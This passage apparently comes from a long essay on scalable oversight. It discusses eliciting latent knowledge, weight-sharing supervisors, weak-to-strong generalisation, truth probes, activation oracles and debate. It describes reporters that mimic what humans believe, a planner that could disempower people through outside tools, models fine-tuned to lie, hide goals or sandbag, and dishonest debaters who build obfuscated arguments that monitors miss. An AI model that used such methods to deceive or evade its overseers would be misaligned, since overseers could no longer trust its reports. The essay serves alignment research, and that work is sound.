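These rules favor the readable side, though. Each has a short exact program, and most are textbook exercises that GPT-5 will have seen in training, so the prior came from its own weights. Even so, GPT-5 never found the program for the rule in the last row, whose scrambling comes from SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function. Nobody knows whether any short program captures what a large predictor has learned about proteins or cameras, and these experiments don't include such a case.

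Text and weights may also do different jobs. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) introduces a training method that alternates between updating a model's weights and evolving its instructions. On 221 hard fact-checking problems, the paper reports an accuracy of 16.4% from weight training alone, 19.3% when the search for instructions came after weight training, and 21.2% when the two alternated. The gap between the last two figures is only about four problems. It is more telling that the jointly trained weights dropped to 17.9% with instructions written for the original model. The effect of the instructions depended on the weights they were used with, so a person couldn't learn everything the instructions do by reading them.

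Some evidence also suggests that searching through text stops producing better results as the search gets more computation. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) examines methods in which language models write the instructions and background material for a task. With Qwen3 models on four datasets, improvement did not correlate significantly with the number of model calls or the amount of text processed. The extra computation may go to candidates that don't work or to rewording the same advice. Results from four datasets can't show that more computation never helps, but the notes can keep up with ever larger predictors only if the search keeps improving them.

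The reader may also be a limit. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that changing a model's weights can produce behaviour that was previously too unlikely to appear in any practical amount of sampling. Whether prompts could also produce it depends on the model. A person reading notes is like a model with fixed weights, since the notes can inform them but gradient descent can't rewire them. No experiment here used human readers or asked people how plausible the winning text was, so the half of Christiano's formula that contains the human prior remains untested.

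### Notes too long for anyone to read

A few pages of notes cannot hold everything a large network learns, so Christiano wanted to use amplification or debate to let the notes grow to the size of a library. In a debate, two AI systems would argue about what to predict if all the notes were true, quoting the relevant passages, and the person would read only those passages. *Notes on Learning the Prior* compares this to answering each question after a few hours with Wikipedia.

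Amplification could also work without notes if the assistants had access to the dataset D. Barnes thinks this would take a ridiculous amount of computation. Whenever an answer depended on a pattern across the whole dataset, the tree of subquestions would need a branch as large as the dataset, and it might need another for the next question. Notes let the system go through the data once and reuse what it found. Without them, people could use an enormous amount of computation to answer such questions from scratch, give up on them, or trust a model's unsupported answer, so she thinks reducing the computation is partly a safety benefit.

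A library might run to trillions of words. Christiano's first idea was to store it in a second network, which would produce the library's millionth word when given the number one million. A long string of words would probably be too hard to produce this way, so he preferred a tree, in which each complicated item is explained through slightly simpler ones, down to items a person could read.

About a year later he had mostly abandoned this. The notes only have to compete with the predictor's weights, which are already a compressed form of what can be learned from the data. He therefore came to expect the notes to be about the same size as the weights, and thought they would have to reflect the network's structure. He added that this seemed really hard and might be the original problem in another form. Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, also thought the notes would probably end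 up being weights.

Barnes had already described notes of this kind, which consist of a network with labels on its parts, such as "neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". The optimiser adjusts the weights and the labels together. A labelled network spares people a lot of work that is hard to do from written instructions. For example, a blind person with only written instructions for recognising a husky would have to calculate the edges of shapes from a list of pixels, but with a labelled network they could check whether the parts for pointed ears and thick fur were active.

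The labels still have to be true, but labelling the snow detector "husky" doesn't make the predictions on D any worse. Barnes hopes people would give such a label a low prior, because they could see that the part takes no account of ears, tail or fur. For a network with billions of parameters, they would have to judge whether an enormous number of labels fit together.

At this point the proposal resembles Microscope AI, in which people train a network, study what it has learned, and use that knowledge without running the network to make decisions. The remaining difference is that in Microscope AI people look for an explanation after training, while imitative generalisation requires the training search itself to produce something people can understand. This could matter a lot if most good networks are unreadable but a few equally good ones are readable, though it doesn't help if none are.

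### Judging a library a few statements at a time

People may need only a few passages from the notes to answer a question, but Prior(Z) is a judgement about all the notes. In a 2022 post, *Learning the smooth prior*, Irving, Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger asked how people could make this judgement. *Notes on Learning the Prior* works through their problem for notes made of plain statements, where Prior(Z) is the probability that every statement is true.

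Suppose there are 1,000 statements and people are 99% sure of each. If the statements are independent, the chance that all are true is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. If they are all rewordings of one statement, the chance is 99%. The log-probability penalty is about 14.5 bits in the first case and almost zero in the second. With a million statements, the gap grows to about 14,500 bits, enough to overwhelm any sensible comparison between two sets of notes. If even one statement is certainly false, the probability of the whole library is zero.

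So the answer depends on how the statements are related, and people can hold only a few statements in mind at once. If each statement depended on only a handful of others, people could consider those together, but Irving gives a counterexample in which each sentence is closely tied to a great many others. Many language models store sentences as points in a continuous space. Suppose we start at the point for "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf" and move in tiny steps towards "Ripe tomatoes are usually red". The next sentence might call the husky big instead of large. Neighbouring sentences say almost the same thing, so there is no place along the way to divide them into separate groups, even though the two ends have nothing to do with each other.

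An earlier experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues found roughly this behaviour in a real model, but halfway between two unrelated sentences, the model also produced "i can't do it" and then "i can do it". A library that contains both statements cannot be true, so the statements may need probabilities, which would make the calculations even harder.

Irving then considered a weaker assumption, that people could work out the probability of the whole from their judgements about every group of up to n statements, for some manageable n. *Notes on Learning the Prior* uses a four-sided die to show that this can't be strictly true. The statements "the roll is 1 or 2", "the roll is 1 or 3" and "the roll is 1 or 4" each have a probability of one half. Each pair has a probability of one quarter, and so do all three together, because they are all true only when the roll is 1. Replacing the last statement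 with "the roll is 2 or 3" leaves the probabilities of the single statements and the pairs unchanged, but the three can never be true together.

Someone who looked only at pairs couldn't tell these cases apart, and a dishonest debater could use the pairs from one case to argue for the answer to the other. Similar examples exist for groups of any size. Irving and Shah proposed working out mathematically exactly when the assumption fails, so that people could either forbid arguments that exploit the failure or be sure that a short rebuttal always exists. In a comment on the later notes, Irving said he didn't see how a model's statistical knowledge could reach people without some such simplification. Either the error from that simplification is smaller than the available safety margin, or people need another way to restrict a model to acting on knowledge they can interpret.

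### Notes with no diamond in them

Even if all these difficulties were solved, the vault's owner might be no better off. Christiano and colleagues represent people's understanding of the vault as a Bayes net, a diagram of variables with arrows showing which ones depend on which. The diagram has a variable for the diamond and another for the robber. Imitative generalisation searches for changes to this diagram that would let people better predict what the camera shows. Ideally, the search adds what people don't know, such as some fact about transistors, and leaves the diamond variable unchanged.

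In the worst case, though, the best diagram has no variable for the diamond, a problem called ontology mismatch. People who adopted it could predict every frame of the video without knowing how to use it to tell whether anyone had stolen anything. It would be worse still if the diagram kept a variable called "diamond" whose meaning had changed without anyone noticing.

The human prior gives only limited protection against diagrams without diamonds. Suppose people find such a diagram a billion times less plausible than a familiar one, which puts it about 30 bits behind. If it predicts each frame of video just 0.01 bits better, it catches up after 3,000 frames, or about two minutes of film. The formula lets good evidence outweigh a low prior, even when the prior is low because people want to keep diamonds in the diagram. People could forbid any diagram without diamonds, but the permitted diagrams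 may then predict less well, and someone else will use the better one.

As an example of how strange such a diagram could be, Christiano and colleagues imagine a system that makes long-range forecasts from principles about how ideas spread through societies, without representing what any individual wants or believes. Someone could translate those principles into claims about individuals, but the system would not need the translation. Christiano and colleagues also point to large language models, where some of the internal structure is recognisable but much of it is not. In 2021 they thought the unrecognisable part might be human concepts nobody had identified yet, or something with no short explanation. People might instead need gradient descent only for narrow subjects like transistors, and keep their own picture of everything else. Christiano and colleagues set this milder possibility aside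 because they wanted a method that would work even if it were false.

Even if a diagram is strange, the right match between it and everyday things might still "click into place", as the right key does in a simple cipher that swaps letters of the alphabet. There are about 4 × 10^26 ways to swap 26 letters, but any reader of English can recognize the right one because it turns a page of nonsense into English.

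A match between a network's concepts and human ones could be easy to recognise but hard to find. People can solve substitution ciphers without trying every possibility because they can tell when they are partly right. The most common symbol is probably "e", and a few correct letters suggest the next. If a match between a network and human concepts made sense only once nearly all of it was right, the search could be hopeless even with a perfect judge. People solving a cipher also know that the message is in English, while people searching for a match with a network may not know that one exists. Christiano and colleagues were unsure whether matching a model's concepts to human ones made up 5% or 50% of the remaining difficulty.

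## Whether sharing weights with a model gives the overseer its knowledge

If people build the overseer's assistants out of the model itself, they might not have to search from scratch for a match between the model's concepts and their own. Under weight sharing, the assistants use the same parameters and activations as the predictor. Activations are the numbers a network calculates between its input and its output. Gradient descent trains the assistants and the predictor together, so anything the predictor learns in order to predict what the camera will record would also be available to the assistants with little extra computation.

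The sceptics' case largely assumes that the overseer starts without the model's knowledge and has to work to acquire it, either by reverse engineering the model or by doing science. Sharing weights with the model would remove much of that work. *Towards formalizing universality* lists weight sharing among the ways to make universality practical, though Christiano doubted that it would be enough by itself.

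### Two heads on one model

In December 2022, Christiano described to Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company, how he pictured a model and its overseer sharing weights. A single network has two heads, which are separate sets of final layers on top of the same shared layers. One head, the planner, proposes actions. The other, the supervisor, answers people's questions about what those actions would do, such as how turning on a machine would affect the temperature in a room. People use the answers to decide how much reward the planner gets. They also score the supervisor by questioning it further and comparing its answer with alternatives. Gradient descent adjusts the shared layers so that they help both heads.

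The second head takes little extra compute because the shared layers have already done most of the computation. Human judgement takes more resources, but people don't have to judge every action. In another exchange, Christiano estimated that an overseer can use ten times the agent's resources and still be practical if it evaluates fewer than one action in ten.

Alfour doubted that the supervisor would keep up with the planner. Suppose the supervisor can judge plans that finish within a day, and the planner then becomes able to plan years ahead. The planner proposes a plan that goes wrong in the third year, and the supervisor approves it. Christiano asked what would give the planner this ability without also giving it to the supervisor. If the planner has become better at deduction or forecasting, gradient descent has put the improvement in layers that both heads use. Alfour suggested that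 the planner might learn by acting, for instance by trying ten teaching techniques from the internet to find one that works, but the supervisor sees the results of those trials too.

Alfour's other worry, which is harder to answer, is that the planner may take notes, use tools or write a successor, so that more and more of the thinking happens outside the shared network. Christiano replied that the supervisor would judge each of these steps before the planner took it, so a planner that set out to build a dangerous successor would get a low reward. He also thought the objection only moved the problem, since it explains why the first system is hard to align by saying that the next one will be. Still, the two agreed in principle that a network with something as simple as pencil and paper can do kinds of thinking that don't happen inside the network alone, and that such a system could end up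 disempowering everyone without representing that fact anywhere inside itself, in which case a second head could not report it.

### Why the supervisor may not report what it could

Christiano's replies to Alfour are mostly about whether the supervisor could know what the planner knows, but he also gave a reason to expect the supervisor to use that knowledge. Gradient descent could produce a supervisor that reports the planner's beliefs, so he argued that it should produce a different supervisor only if that one scores higher. This doesn't follow, because a different supervisor can score equally well.

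Christiano and colleagues had shown how this could happen in the vault example, where the reporter is a second head on the predictor. They treat both the predictor and a person as Bayes nets, the diagrams of linked variables that imitative generalisation was supposed to improve. Suppose the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, while the person has a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The direct translator finds the diamond among the predictor's variables and sets the person's variable to match. The human simulator uses only the sequence of actions and the video to work out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer.

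Both reporters have access to everything the predictor has calculated. The human simulator simply doesn't use the part about the diamond.

The human simulator and the translator score alike in training because people can label only cases they understand, such as clumsy thefts, where a person's beliefs would match what happened. If a person mistakenly labels a missing diamond as safe, the human simulator scores higher than the translator because it predicts the mistake.

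An obvious remedy is to penalise complexity, so that training favours the shorter of the two reporters. The direct translator has to define each human concept in the predictor's terms, and it is favoured only while that translation is shorter than the model of human reasoning that the human simulator needs. The model of human reasoning stays the same length however large the predictor becomes, but the length of the translation depends on the predictor. For example, the model of human reasoning might take a million bits, and the translation 50,000 if the predictor represents the world as solid objects. The translation would be longer for a predictor that works with molecules and longer still for one that works with atoms, with no obvious limit short of a million bits. Christiano and colleagues admit that physics has only so many layers, but they think translation could already be complicated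 for existing networks.

Weight sharing can also make the human simulator shorter. A predictor that forecasts what people do must already contain some model of how they answer questions, and a second head can reuse that model. The sharing meant to give the overseer the predictor's knowledge of the diamond therefore also gives it a model of what people will believe about the diamond, with almost no added length.

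Penalising computing time looks more promising. The predictor has already computed where the diamond is, so the translator can look up the answer, while the simulator has to infer it from the video as a person would. The translator loses this advantage if the training questions are easy for a person to reason about and the predictor is so large that even looking up an answer takes a lot of computation. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that some set of training questions would be hard enough to give the translator a lasting advantage.

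"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalising reporters that rely on late stages of the predictor's calculation. The predictor produces the video last, so a reporter that relies on it is suspect. The penalty fails if a robber first rigs the camera so that it will always show a diamond, and only then decides whether to steal the diamond. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor can calculate what a person will believe, but not yet what will happen to the diamond. A reporter that used only the stages up to that point would say that the diamond is safe.

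The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022), which reports on a public contest for ideas, describes a proposal under which training could reward reporters whose answers vary more. If the camera shows identical pictures in two imagined worlds but the diamond is still there in only one, the human simulator has to give the same answers in both, while the direct translator doesn't. However, a reporter can also vary its answers by inventing things, so rewarding variety helps only if something else ties the variation to what happened in the room.

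### Drawing the parameters in two steps

In the summer of 2021, before the vault report, Christiano proposed changing the prior so that it would penalize honesty no more than mimicry. Hubinger worked through the idea with him in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021), and *Understanding the two head strategy for teaching ML* (2022) explains it more simply.

The network in this proposal has a model of the world and a function that turns the model's conclusions into answers. An honest function translates the question into the world model's terms and translates the result back. A mimicking function outputs what the world model implies a person would say. Suppose the world model takes N bits to describe, the honest function takes another 10,000, and the mimicking function takes another 1,000. The honest function is longer because it has to specify what words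 mean, while the mimicking function can treat the question as a string of characters to put in front of a simulated person. A prior that favours short descriptions would therefore favour the mimicking function, which is 9,000 bits shorter.

Christiano's scheme gives the network two answering functions and fills in its parameters in stages:

1. Draw the first group of parameters from the prior. In the hoped-for case, they define an honest function, a mimicking function, and the world model apart from how people think and speak.
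2. Draw the second group, which supplies the rest. If the two functions disagree on any training question, discard this group and draw again until they agree.
3. Keep the network if it fits the training answers. Otherwise start again.

Nobody could afford to train a network like this. The procedure describes which networks a practical training method should prefer, and Christiano hoped that alternating steps of gradient descent could approximate it. Write a for the first group, b for the second and G for agreement. The probability of a pair that passes the test is then

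p_G(a, b) = p(a, b) / p(G | a)

where p is the original prior. Dividing by p(G | a) gives the largest boost to a first group that the second group would rarely satisfy by chance. One analogy compares a to a door and b to whatever someone uses to open it. Almost anything will push open an unlocked door, but only one key will open a complicated lock, so the lock reveals far more about the key.

Two mimicking functions agree whatever the second group contains, so requiring agreement gives them no advantage. An honest function and a mimicking one agree only if the people in the world model use language correctly. If a random draw has a 1 in 2^10,000 chance of producing such people, requiring agreement saves 10,000 bits.

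| Training and functions | Bits before the test | Bits saved by agreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, mimicking | N + 1,000 | 0 | N + 1,000 |
| Ordinary, honest | N + 10,000 | 0 | N + 10,000 |
| Two steps, both mimicking | N + 1,000 | 0 | N + 1,000 |
| Two steps, one honest and one mimicking | N + 11,000 | 10,000 | N + 1,000 |

Specifying the honest function saves about as many bits as it uses, because an account of what words mean is also most of an account of how people use them. But this only makes the honest function tie with one that mimics people. To favor the honest function, Christiano wanted to add questions that an unaided person gets wrong and that people with AI assistants and better records get right. A function that mimics an unaided person would get these questions wrong. A function could still mimic the assisted people, but he hoped that this would take more bits,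 since their answers come from a more complicated process.

Hubinger found several ways for a dishonest network to get the same reduction. The first group of parameters can impose any condition on the second, and only the statement of that condition counts against the network. A mimicking network could therefore require that the world model predict half of each training input from the other half. Random draws would then continue until the world model was nearly right, so most of the network's knowledge would not count against it. An honest network could impose the same condition, but the condition would already determine how people use language, so agreement between the functions would bring little further reduction.

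To stop this, Hubinger considered testing agreement on every possible input, so that the condition can't exploit the training data. But people would be mistaken about many of those inputs, and an honest function should disagree with them there. The test should therefore apply only where the person in the world model understands the question. But then a simulated person who understands nothing passes automatically. Hubinger calls this the "rocks for brains" problem and considers it basically fatal to the revised scheme. The simulated people could also be simpler if nothing complicated ever happened to them. For example, if none of them ever chooses to live for a million years, the model never has to compute what such a person would say.

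A commenter raised the separate difficulty that a question like "How should I go about designing a chair?" has many honest answers, unlike a question about how many chairs are in a room. Choosing among those answers requires knowing what the person asking cares about. A function that chooses well may have to model people closely, which makes honesty harder to distinguish from mimicry. Hubinger was more optimistic that a function trained to be honest on narrow questions would also be honest on broader ones.

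Christiano later wrote in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* that he didn't think the scheme had succeeded, though he was still fairly optimistic that some approach could deal with the underlying problems. A smaller version of the idea may be easier to test. *Understanding the two head strategy for teaching ML* points out that the same procedure could find the second-simplest rule that fits some data, and suggests trying this on dog recognition. If the simplest rule identifies huskies by the snow around them, the second-simplest might identify them by features of the animal.

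### Strong students with weak teachers

These arguments concern the worst case, and gradient descent may still favour honest answers in ordinary networks. Experiments can test this if the researchers know something the supervisor doesn't.

Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI set up such a test in 2023, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained a small model to do a task, used its imperfect answers as labels to train a much larger model, and checked the larger model against the correct answers. If the student only copied its teacher, it would do no better than the teacher. They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

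(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the score of the same large model after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling.

The students usually did better than their teachers. On language tasks, the median recovery was about 25% at the widest gap in size, where a model at the level of GPT-2 taught GPT-4. It rose to nearly 80% when the researchers changed the training to let the student keep confident answers its teacher disagreed with. But ordinary training recovered only about 10% when the task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer.

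The student got some facts right that its teacher got wrong, so gradient descent doesn't always produce a model that mimics its teacher. But the researchers had the correct answers all along, and Burns and colleagues gave two reasons why the method might work less well when the teachers are people instead of a small model. Human errors could be easier to imitate than a small model's, because large models learn from vast amounts of human writing. GPT-4 may also have seen people solve similar tasks in that writing, but a model won't have seen people work out facts that no person knows.

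In 2025, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tried removing the teacher. They had a model label examples itself, searching for labels that were consistent and that it could predict from one another, and then trained it on those labels. The method guessed an author's gender from a piece of writing correctly about 80% of the time, compared with only about 60% for people. The authors' genders were on record, so the researchers could again check the result. The method failed when the right labels followed an arbitrary preference, such as liking poems that mention the sun. It can bring out a distinction that already stands out to the model, but nobody knows whether "the diamond is really there" would stand out to the vault's predictor.

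### Probes for what a model knows

Another approach is to read the shared activations directly with a probe, a small classifier, often just a weighted sum, that estimates some fact from a network's activations. Friedl and colleagues' theorem is about methods based only on behaviour, so it doesn't cover probes.

In 2022, Burns and another group of colleagues trained a probe without labels for which statements were true, using known answers only to score it. They gave a model each statement along with its negation, and looked for a direction in the activations that assigned the two opposite values. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe was on average 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers. But negating a statement changes more than its truth. In 2023, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues added the opinion of a character called Alice to the text, and the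 method often found her opinion instead of the truth, which made the probe a small human simulator. They also proved that arbitrary features unrelated to knowledge satisfy the method's training objective equally well.

Labels for some of the easy cases help. Alex Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer correctly in most contexts but to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. They trained probes on contexts where the models answered correctly and tested them on contexts where Bob appeared. The best kind of probe recovered 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts in how well true statements could be told from false ones, and 75% on questions harder than any it was trained on. This is close to what the vault's owner needs, which is a reporter that learns from easy questions and stays accurate on hard ones when the model's output is wrong.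 However, the researchers again knew the right answers. They had also created the errors by briefly fine-tuning a model that could already answer correctly, which may have left the correct answer unusually easy to find.

Anthropic ran comparable tests of honesty on models that lie. It fine-tuned one model to follow a secret instruction and deny it, and another to pursue a hidden goal and lie about it. A third answered maths questions correctly only if the prompt contained a strong password. Of the remedies it tried, training the models to be honest in general, on data unrelated to the tests, worked best. Anthropic could recognise the lies because it had trained the secrets into the models. These models also differ from a human simulator, which has no hidden secret and answers wrongly because it never uses the relevant fact.

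### Turning activations into words

An overseer needs to ask many questions, but each probe covers only one, chosen in advance. Since late 2024, researchers have trained language models to describe activations in ordinary language.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) comes closest to testing whether shared weights help. An "explainer" model learns to describe what part of a target model represents. For example, if a direction in the activations responds to Tokyo, NYC and Paris, a good description is "city names". Models generally explained themselves better than other models explained them, even when the other model was considerably more capable. So an overseer does seem to gain something from sharing the target's weights. The result covers only questions that existing interpretability methods could already answer, because those methods supplied the correct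 explanations for training and scoring.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer free-form questions about activations. Each oracle starts as a copy of the model whose activations it will read. The researchers insert those activations into the oracle's prompt in place of ordinary words and train it on English questions whose answers they know. They then test it on unfamiliar cases, including models that other researchers had fine-tuned to hide something. On four such auditing tasks, the best oracles matched or beat earlier methods that look inside the model, and on three they were the best method of any kind. They could recover knowledge that fine-tuning had added and that appeared nowhere in the text the model was reading. This is the most encouraging result of the group for an overseer, although the auditors could confirm each discovery only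 because somebody had planted it.

Even an oracle copied from a model can fail to put into words what the model represents. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether a concept is present in the activations from whether the oracle can turn it into the intended answer. The paper examines fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. If such an oracle reported that nothing was wrong, an overseer would have no way to tell whether the report was correct or the result of a blind spot.

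The oracle's own confidence may not help either. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model* (2026) studied four oracles and found, by steering their activations, that the internal direction for stated confidence was almost unrelated to the one for being correct. Another group reduced false answers by sampling several times and keeping only answers that agreed often enough. This should catch an oracle that is guessing, but not a human simulator, which would give the same wrong answer every time.

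These oracles all learn from questions with known answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that doesn't need known answers. One language model turns an activation into a written description, and a second rebuilds the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original (Anthropic, *Natural language autoencoders*). The rebuilt activations are far off at first, but they improve with training, and the descriptions become more informative. The researchers tested the method on three versions of Claude, up to Opus 4.6.

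Since this training doesn't need an answer key, it could in principle bring out facts that people don't know, but it is hard to know when to believe the resulting descriptions. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that they make demonstrably false claims about the text the model was reading, and that the rate of such claims doesn't fall with further training. People can catch these errors by checking the text, but they have no such check on descriptions of what the model has worked out for itself, which an overseer needs most.

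The score may also reward descriptions whose words don't have their normal meanings, since these can still help the second model rebuild an activation if both models use the words in the same way. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) tested this by starting some autoencoders with implausible descriptions, such as saying that a baking recipe was about dogs. Training raised the plausibility of their descriptions only from 0.08% to 0.7%, and lowered it from 21% to 7.6% in autoencoders that started with plausible ones. An implausible description could still be true, since the model might really have been representing dogs, and these results may not carry over to larger models. But if they do, gradient descent can improve the score while the descriptions become less plausible, and an overseer can't rely on a good score to show that "diamond" in a description has its normal meaning.

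## Whether many small human judgements can reach every conclusion a computation reaches

In debate and amplification, each person judges a small piece of an argument in words, and the overseer knows what those judgements together establish, without having to read the predictor's activations. For this to work, the predictor's conclusions must be supported by arguments that people can check in small steps, and someone must be able to find the steps that matter. Researchers have proved that small judgements can reach a very wide range of conclusions, but the proofs assume that the AI systems argue perfectly and have unlimited computing power, which isn't true of real systems.

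### What perfect play can settle

Complexity theory sorts problems by how quickly the time or memory needed to solve them grows with n, the length of the question. A problem is in the class P if some program solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n². It is in PSPACE if some program solves it using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, however long the program takes. Such a program can run for a very long time, because 100 bits of memory can pass through 2^100 states before repeating one. PSPACE therefore includes simulating a physical system for an exponential number of steps, and playing Go perfectly with a limit on the number of turns.

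Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, and asked which problems debate could then solve. A judge working alone can solve the problems in P. If an AI system proposes a solution and the judge only checks it, as with a school timetable that must break no rules, they can solve the problems in a larger class called NP. Letting an opponent reply reaches further still, and if the number of statements can grow as a fixed power of n, debate with perfect play solves every problem in PSPACE. This is because the answer to any yes/no question q in PSPACE is "yes" exactly when

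∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1

In words, the debater arguing for "yes" can choose an opening statement, and then a further statement after each reply, so that the judge ends by saying yes whatever the opponent replies. This means that the debater has a winning strategy.

Counting primes shows how little work the judge has to do. There are 82,025 primes below 2^20 (1,048,576). Suppose a dishonest debater says there are 82,026. The rules require it to say how many are in the lower half of the range, where the true number is 43,390. If it gives that number, it is claiming 38,636 primes in the upper half, one too many, and the opponent picks the upper half. If it says 43,391, the opponent picks the lower half. They then split the chosen half in the same way. After 20 rounds only one number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge has done some subtraction and one primality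 test, and doubling the range would add only one more round.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that for every problem debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. One debater writes down every intermediate result of a calculation, and the other points to one it says is wrong. For a circuit of about a million logic gates, the judge reads 23 bits: 20 to identify the disputed gate, two for its inputs and one for its output.

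Hubinger collected similar results for other methods in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020). He assumed that the human can solve any problem in P and that training reaches its ideal end point, which for amplification is HCH. In weak HCH, people exchange ordinary text that each can read in full. The tree can act as a computer if each person receives the full contents of the computer's memory, carries out one step of the program, and passes the result on. The memory has to fit in a message, so this strategy solves the problems in PSPACE.

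A later proof covers more computations because nobody has to write out the whole memory. For example, a person asked what is in cell 5,000 at step 1,000,000 only needs to ask what was in that cell and its neighbours one step earlier, and whether the program was working there. The cell and step numbers stay short enough to write down even when the computation is exponentially long. In strong HCH, messages can also contain pointers to text that nobody reads in full, so the memory has no limit.

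Debate also becomes more powerful if the rules require saving a copy of each debater whenever it makes a statement. The opponent can later question that copy, which doesn't know what has been said since. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports what this adds.

| Idealised method | Problems it can solve |
|---|---|
| A judge alone | P |
| Debate | at least PSPACE |
| Weak HCH | at least EXP, the problems a program can solve in exponential time |
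| Debate with saved copies | at least NEXP, where every "yes" has a proof of at most exponential length that a program can check in exponential time |
| Strong HCH | every yes/no problem that some program always answers correctly in finite time |

These results are about systems that nobody can build. A commenter on Hubinger's post argued that physical machines can't solve problems outside P and so can't play perfectly, which means a safety argument that assumes perfect play doesn't apply to them. One reply accepted this but didn't think it counted against the methods, since researchers could look for guarantees that also hold for imperfect play. Irving and colleagues call their theorem an analogy. They take it to mean that, in theory, what people can supervise could be limited by the AI systems and their training rather than by the human judge.

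### What the theorems leave out about learned models

In the prime-counting debate, the opponent always knew which half contained the error because it had unlimited computing power and could count the primes itself. Barnes and Christiano say that if both debaters can do only a polynomial amount of work, people can trust only conclusions in a much smaller class called MA. For these problems, someone can write out a complete argument of polynomial length, and a fast checker that may make random choices can verify it. The debaters can no longer use the exponentially long arguments that gave debate its power in theory.

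A predictor may also be right without having any stepwise argument. Barnes and Christiano suggest that people know things in broadly two ways, by working them out step by step and by generalising from data. Experts often know things in the second way. A doctor who has seen thousands of rashes may be right to be 90% sure of a diagnosis, yet be unable to write an argument for it that a layperson could check line by line. The doctor's concepts make the reasoning short, but experience justifies those concepts. Ramanujan's feeling that the answer to the house puzzle was a continued fraction is a more extreme case.

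Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that an AI system's advantage over people is likely to be mostly of this second kind. They cite the widely held view that some standard computer, possibly a quantum one, can efficiently simulate any physical machine. If so, even a superhuman AI is unlikely to solve the hardest cases of the problems in NP, let alone PSPACE. When a system like AlphaFold seems to solve such a problem, it has probably learned something about which cases occur in nature. The PSPACE theorem covers facts that follow from a calculation, but a judge can't confirm what nature tends to produce by checking one step of a calculation, because this takes data, and the relevant pattern may be spread across millions of examples.

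### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Bounded debaters have trouble even with conclusions that do have stepwise arguments. Suppose they debate whether a number is prime, when it is actually the product of two enormous primes. Fast tests can show that it isn't prime without finding its factors, so both debaters know the answer. To argue that it is prime, the dishonest debater splits the range of possible factors into intervals, the same method that exposed the false count of primes, and claims that none of them contains a factor. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't say which without finding a factor, and no known method does that in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer.

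Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows where the flaw in the argument is. Barnes and Christiano don't think the factoring example would cause trouble in practice, because a judge could learn to distrust that style of argument. But when they tested debate with people, they found that a dishonest debater could build less obvious versions for every physics question they were studying.

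The debater starts from an answer, which may be false, and looks for a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The claim must also give anyone who accepts it a good reason to accept the answer. The debater then defends this claim in the same way, and repeats this many times. If the answer is wrong and there are ten such claims, each with an independent 50% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is 1 in 1,024. The argument therefore almost certainly contains a false claim, but the debater doesn't know where.

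The judge has no good way to respond. Suppose a dishonest argument has 10,000 steps, one of which is wrong, and the judge checks 100 of them at random. The judge will find nothing wrong 99% of the time, just as with a sound argument of the same length. In both cases one debater says the argument is probably fine and the other says it probably contains a mistake somewhere. The judge could check nearly every step, but a judge able to do that doesn't need a debate, because the debaters could write out their arguments in full for a model trained to imitate a human checker.

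A judge can't identify dishonest arguments by length alone, because an honest argument may also be long. An honest debater may have reached the answer through a shortcut that the judge has no reason to trust, and then has to replace it with a long chain of explicit steps. Barnes and Christiano found that the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about individual steps in the honest arguments they examined, which they thought was probably unreasonable to expect. They concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough to check or fails only when many of its steps are wrong. They believe that no such argument exists for many important decisions, and that this problem may limit amplification as well as debate.

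In 2024, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras found one way around the problem, doubly-efficient debate. The debaters write out the full argument in a form a person could judge, and an honest debater can then win without much more computation than writing it out takes. The person may need to judge only a single step. But an AI system that wrote software would have to document how and why every piece works. This gives up the main advantage of debate, which is that the debaters explore only the part of the argument they disagree about.

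### Making the prover find the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed which debater has to locate the error. In their protocol, a prover defends an answer by breaking it into subclaims, and an estimator says only how likely each subclaim is to be true. The debate goes as follows:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability for the claim under debate.
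2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another. These imply a new probability for the original claim. The prover gains if the old probability was wrong in the direction it named, and loses if it was wrong in the other direction.
4. The prover chooses one subclaim, and the process repeats with higher stakes. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the estimator's new probabilities.

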